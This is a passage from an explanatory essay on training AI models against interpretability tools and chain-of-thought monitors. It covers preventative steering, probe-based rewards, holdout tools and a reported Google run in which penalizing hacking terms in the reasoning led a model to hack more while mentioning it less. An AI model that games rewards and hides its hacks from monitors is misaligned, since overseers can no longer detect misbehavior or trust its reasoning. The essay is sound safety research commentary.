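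Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its amount of pirate speech is $y = a + b$, where $a$ works through the labeled feature and $b$ through a route that nobody has labeled. Both start at zero, and the training target is $y = 1$, so the loss is $(1 - y)^2$. Ordinary training raises both parameters equally, to $1/2$. If changes to $a$ are blocked, training raises $b$ to 1 instead, and the model produces the same amount of pirate speech entirely through the unlabeled route.

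Now suppose developers leave both parameters free but add 1 to $y$ during training. The loss is zero from the start, so neither parameter changes. When the developers remove the added 1, the pirate speech disappears.

| Training method | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Pirate speech after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Block changes to $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 during training only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

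Chen and colleagues' *preventative steering* works in a similar way. During fine-tuning, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait. They remove the vector afterward. In their experiments, this limited the trait with less damage to general ability than steering against it after training. Goodfire lists preventative steering among the methods that inspired its own.

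Developers have to add the vector at about the right strength. In the example, adding 0.6 leaves the model to learn the remaining 0.4, while adding 1.5 makes it learn −0.5. The vector's direction also has to mean what developers think it means. If the pirate vector overlaps with a direction that helps with math, it supplies some of that help during training. The model may then never learn that part of the skill, and would lack it once the vector is removed.

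Goodfire's best published result is a reduction in false claims. Prasad and colleagues achieved it by using probes to grade text, without modifying the training gradient. Their experiment supports using probes as rewards in one task, but it doesn't test choosing parts of a gradient by their labels, which needs separate evidence.

### The case against training on a tool

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train a model on what their interpretability tools reveal, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior. If training penalizes whatever a tool detects, it favors any change that stops the detection, including changes that leave the misbehavior in place. The model can then keep misbehaving without the tool alerting developers.

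The strongest part of this argument is that developers may not notice when an interpretability tool fails. Yeung and Ramaswamy noticed at once when the Countdown probe stopped tracking correct answers, because they had an exact checker. For a trait such as honesty, the tool may be the best check available. If it fails, its readings improve, and developers have no other way to learn that those readings are wrong.

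Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training against a probe have this problem, but replies that versions with small design changes have held up under substantial training. Its main example is again from Prasad and colleagues, whose probes read a frozen copy of the model and still worked on the trained one.

That result is good evidence against the claim that any training on a tool quickly ruins the tool. It is weaker evidence about traits for which honest improvement is hard. A model can always withdraw a false claim, but a model with an unwanted goal may have no equally easy way to satisfy a probe honestly. The result also comes from a 12-billion-parameter model, and a more capable policy might find exploits that this one missed.

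### Does the outcome depend on the design?

There is a good case for judging each design separately, because a single rule against "training on a tool" would forbid everything from a reward computed from the current model's activations to a baseline that gives the policy no incentive to fool the probe.

The harmfulness experiments fit this view. The probes that Libon and colleagues updated and the frozen copy that Fel and colleagues used both worked better than a fixed probe on the changing model, but neither prevented every exploit.

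Critics can reply that developers can only learn whether a design worked by using a check that training did not affect. Libon and colleagues measured harmfulness separately, and without that measure the fixed probe's loss of zero would have looked like success. So even someone who prefers to judge each design on its merits has a reason to keep some tools out of training.

Leaving a tool out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Ordinary training also changes a model's activations, and Goodfire names drift in what features mean as one of the hardest problems it faces. More broadly, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. A ban on using interpretability tools in training would remove one cause of degradation,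 but developers would still have to retest their tools on every new model.

### Keeping some tools for testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability could serve as a test set for models, a check kept separate from training. Goodfire acknowledges that using the same tools in training could compromise this check, and suggests training with some tools and testing with others as one solution.

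Developers could divide interpretability tools between training and pre-release testing by how much compute they need. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run at every step, such as SAEs. A test before release can take much longer, so developers could use models that answer questions about activations in natural language, or automated agents that investigate a model over many hours. Goodfire is most optimistic about the agents, but it describes all these solutions as hypothetical for now.

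Using some tools in training and keeping others for testing helps only if the tools miss different faults. Suppose a model has 100 possible faults. Tool A, used in training, detects 80 of them, and training removes all 80. Tool B, kept for testing, also detects 80 of the original 100. The table shows how many faults B misses in two cases.

| | Of the 80 that A detects | Of the 20 that A misses | Of all 100 |
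|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Testing tool B's overall accuracy before training can't show whether its mistakes are unrelated to tool A's or the two tools miss mostly the same faults. After training, only the 20 faults that A missed remain, and B finds 16 of them in the first case but only 4 in the second. To distinguish the two cases in advance, developers would have to test B on faults that A is known to miss.

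Goodfire acknowledges in its essay that the most successful interpretability tools so far rely on a shared assumption about how models represent information. It expects tools that don't depend on a fixed list of directions to be better tests.

Natural language autoencoders are more flexible, but they still depend on the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of the autoencoder from copies of that model. If developers then train the model further, they can either use the old autoencoder, which may no longer fit, or build a new one from the changed model. The autoencoder's training also rewards accurate reconstruction of activations without directly rewarding true descriptions, so a description can help rebuild an activation and still mislead a person who reads it. Even so, the descriptions became more informative as training continued, and in an automated test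 they helped agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

A reserved tool also loses value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing the test and each retraining leaves the fault in place but gives it an independent new chance. The probability of at least one pass in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

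The developers did not use gradients from the test to train the models, but they still selected for models that pass it. They could reduce the risk from this selection by trying to explain each failure before they train again, and by recording how many models they have tested.

### What laboratories do

Google's policy for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is close to the critics' position. Developers monitor this reasoning for the same purpose as they monitor features, and the same problem arises if training penalizes what it reveals. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak et al. (2025) describe this monitoring as a promising but imperfect way to detect an intent to misbehave. They warn that monitorability may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

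Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain this with a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts) accidentally also applied to the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

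If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. The number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, much less than the hacking terms did. The model may have started describing its hacks in less obvious words, or the signs may count hacks poorly. Either way, a monitor that checked only for those terms would have indicated a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

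In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The closest parallel among feature-based methods is a probe that reads the model during training, because the probe's reading can also change while the behavior stays the same.

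Written reasoning is also becoming less informative for other reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given higher priority to monitoring activations. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

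This makes the critics' concern more pressing. When developers can learn less from written reasoning, they depend more on tools that read activations, so they lose more if training degrades those tools.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress through experiments. Goodfire similarly treats better training results as a measure of progress in interpretability. Such measures keep research tied to useful outcomes, but success in training doesn't prove that a tool's labels are accurate. SAEPO, for example, kept much of its gain with an autoencoder whose features people could not easily name.

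Developers can also use a tool to find the cause of a problem and then fix it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders to investigate why the model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and traced the problem to malformed training data. Developers can correct such data without using the tool's output as a reward, and they can confirm the diagnosis by inspecting the data. This puts much less optimization pressure on the tool than thousands of training steps would, but it works only when the problem has a cause they can find and correct.
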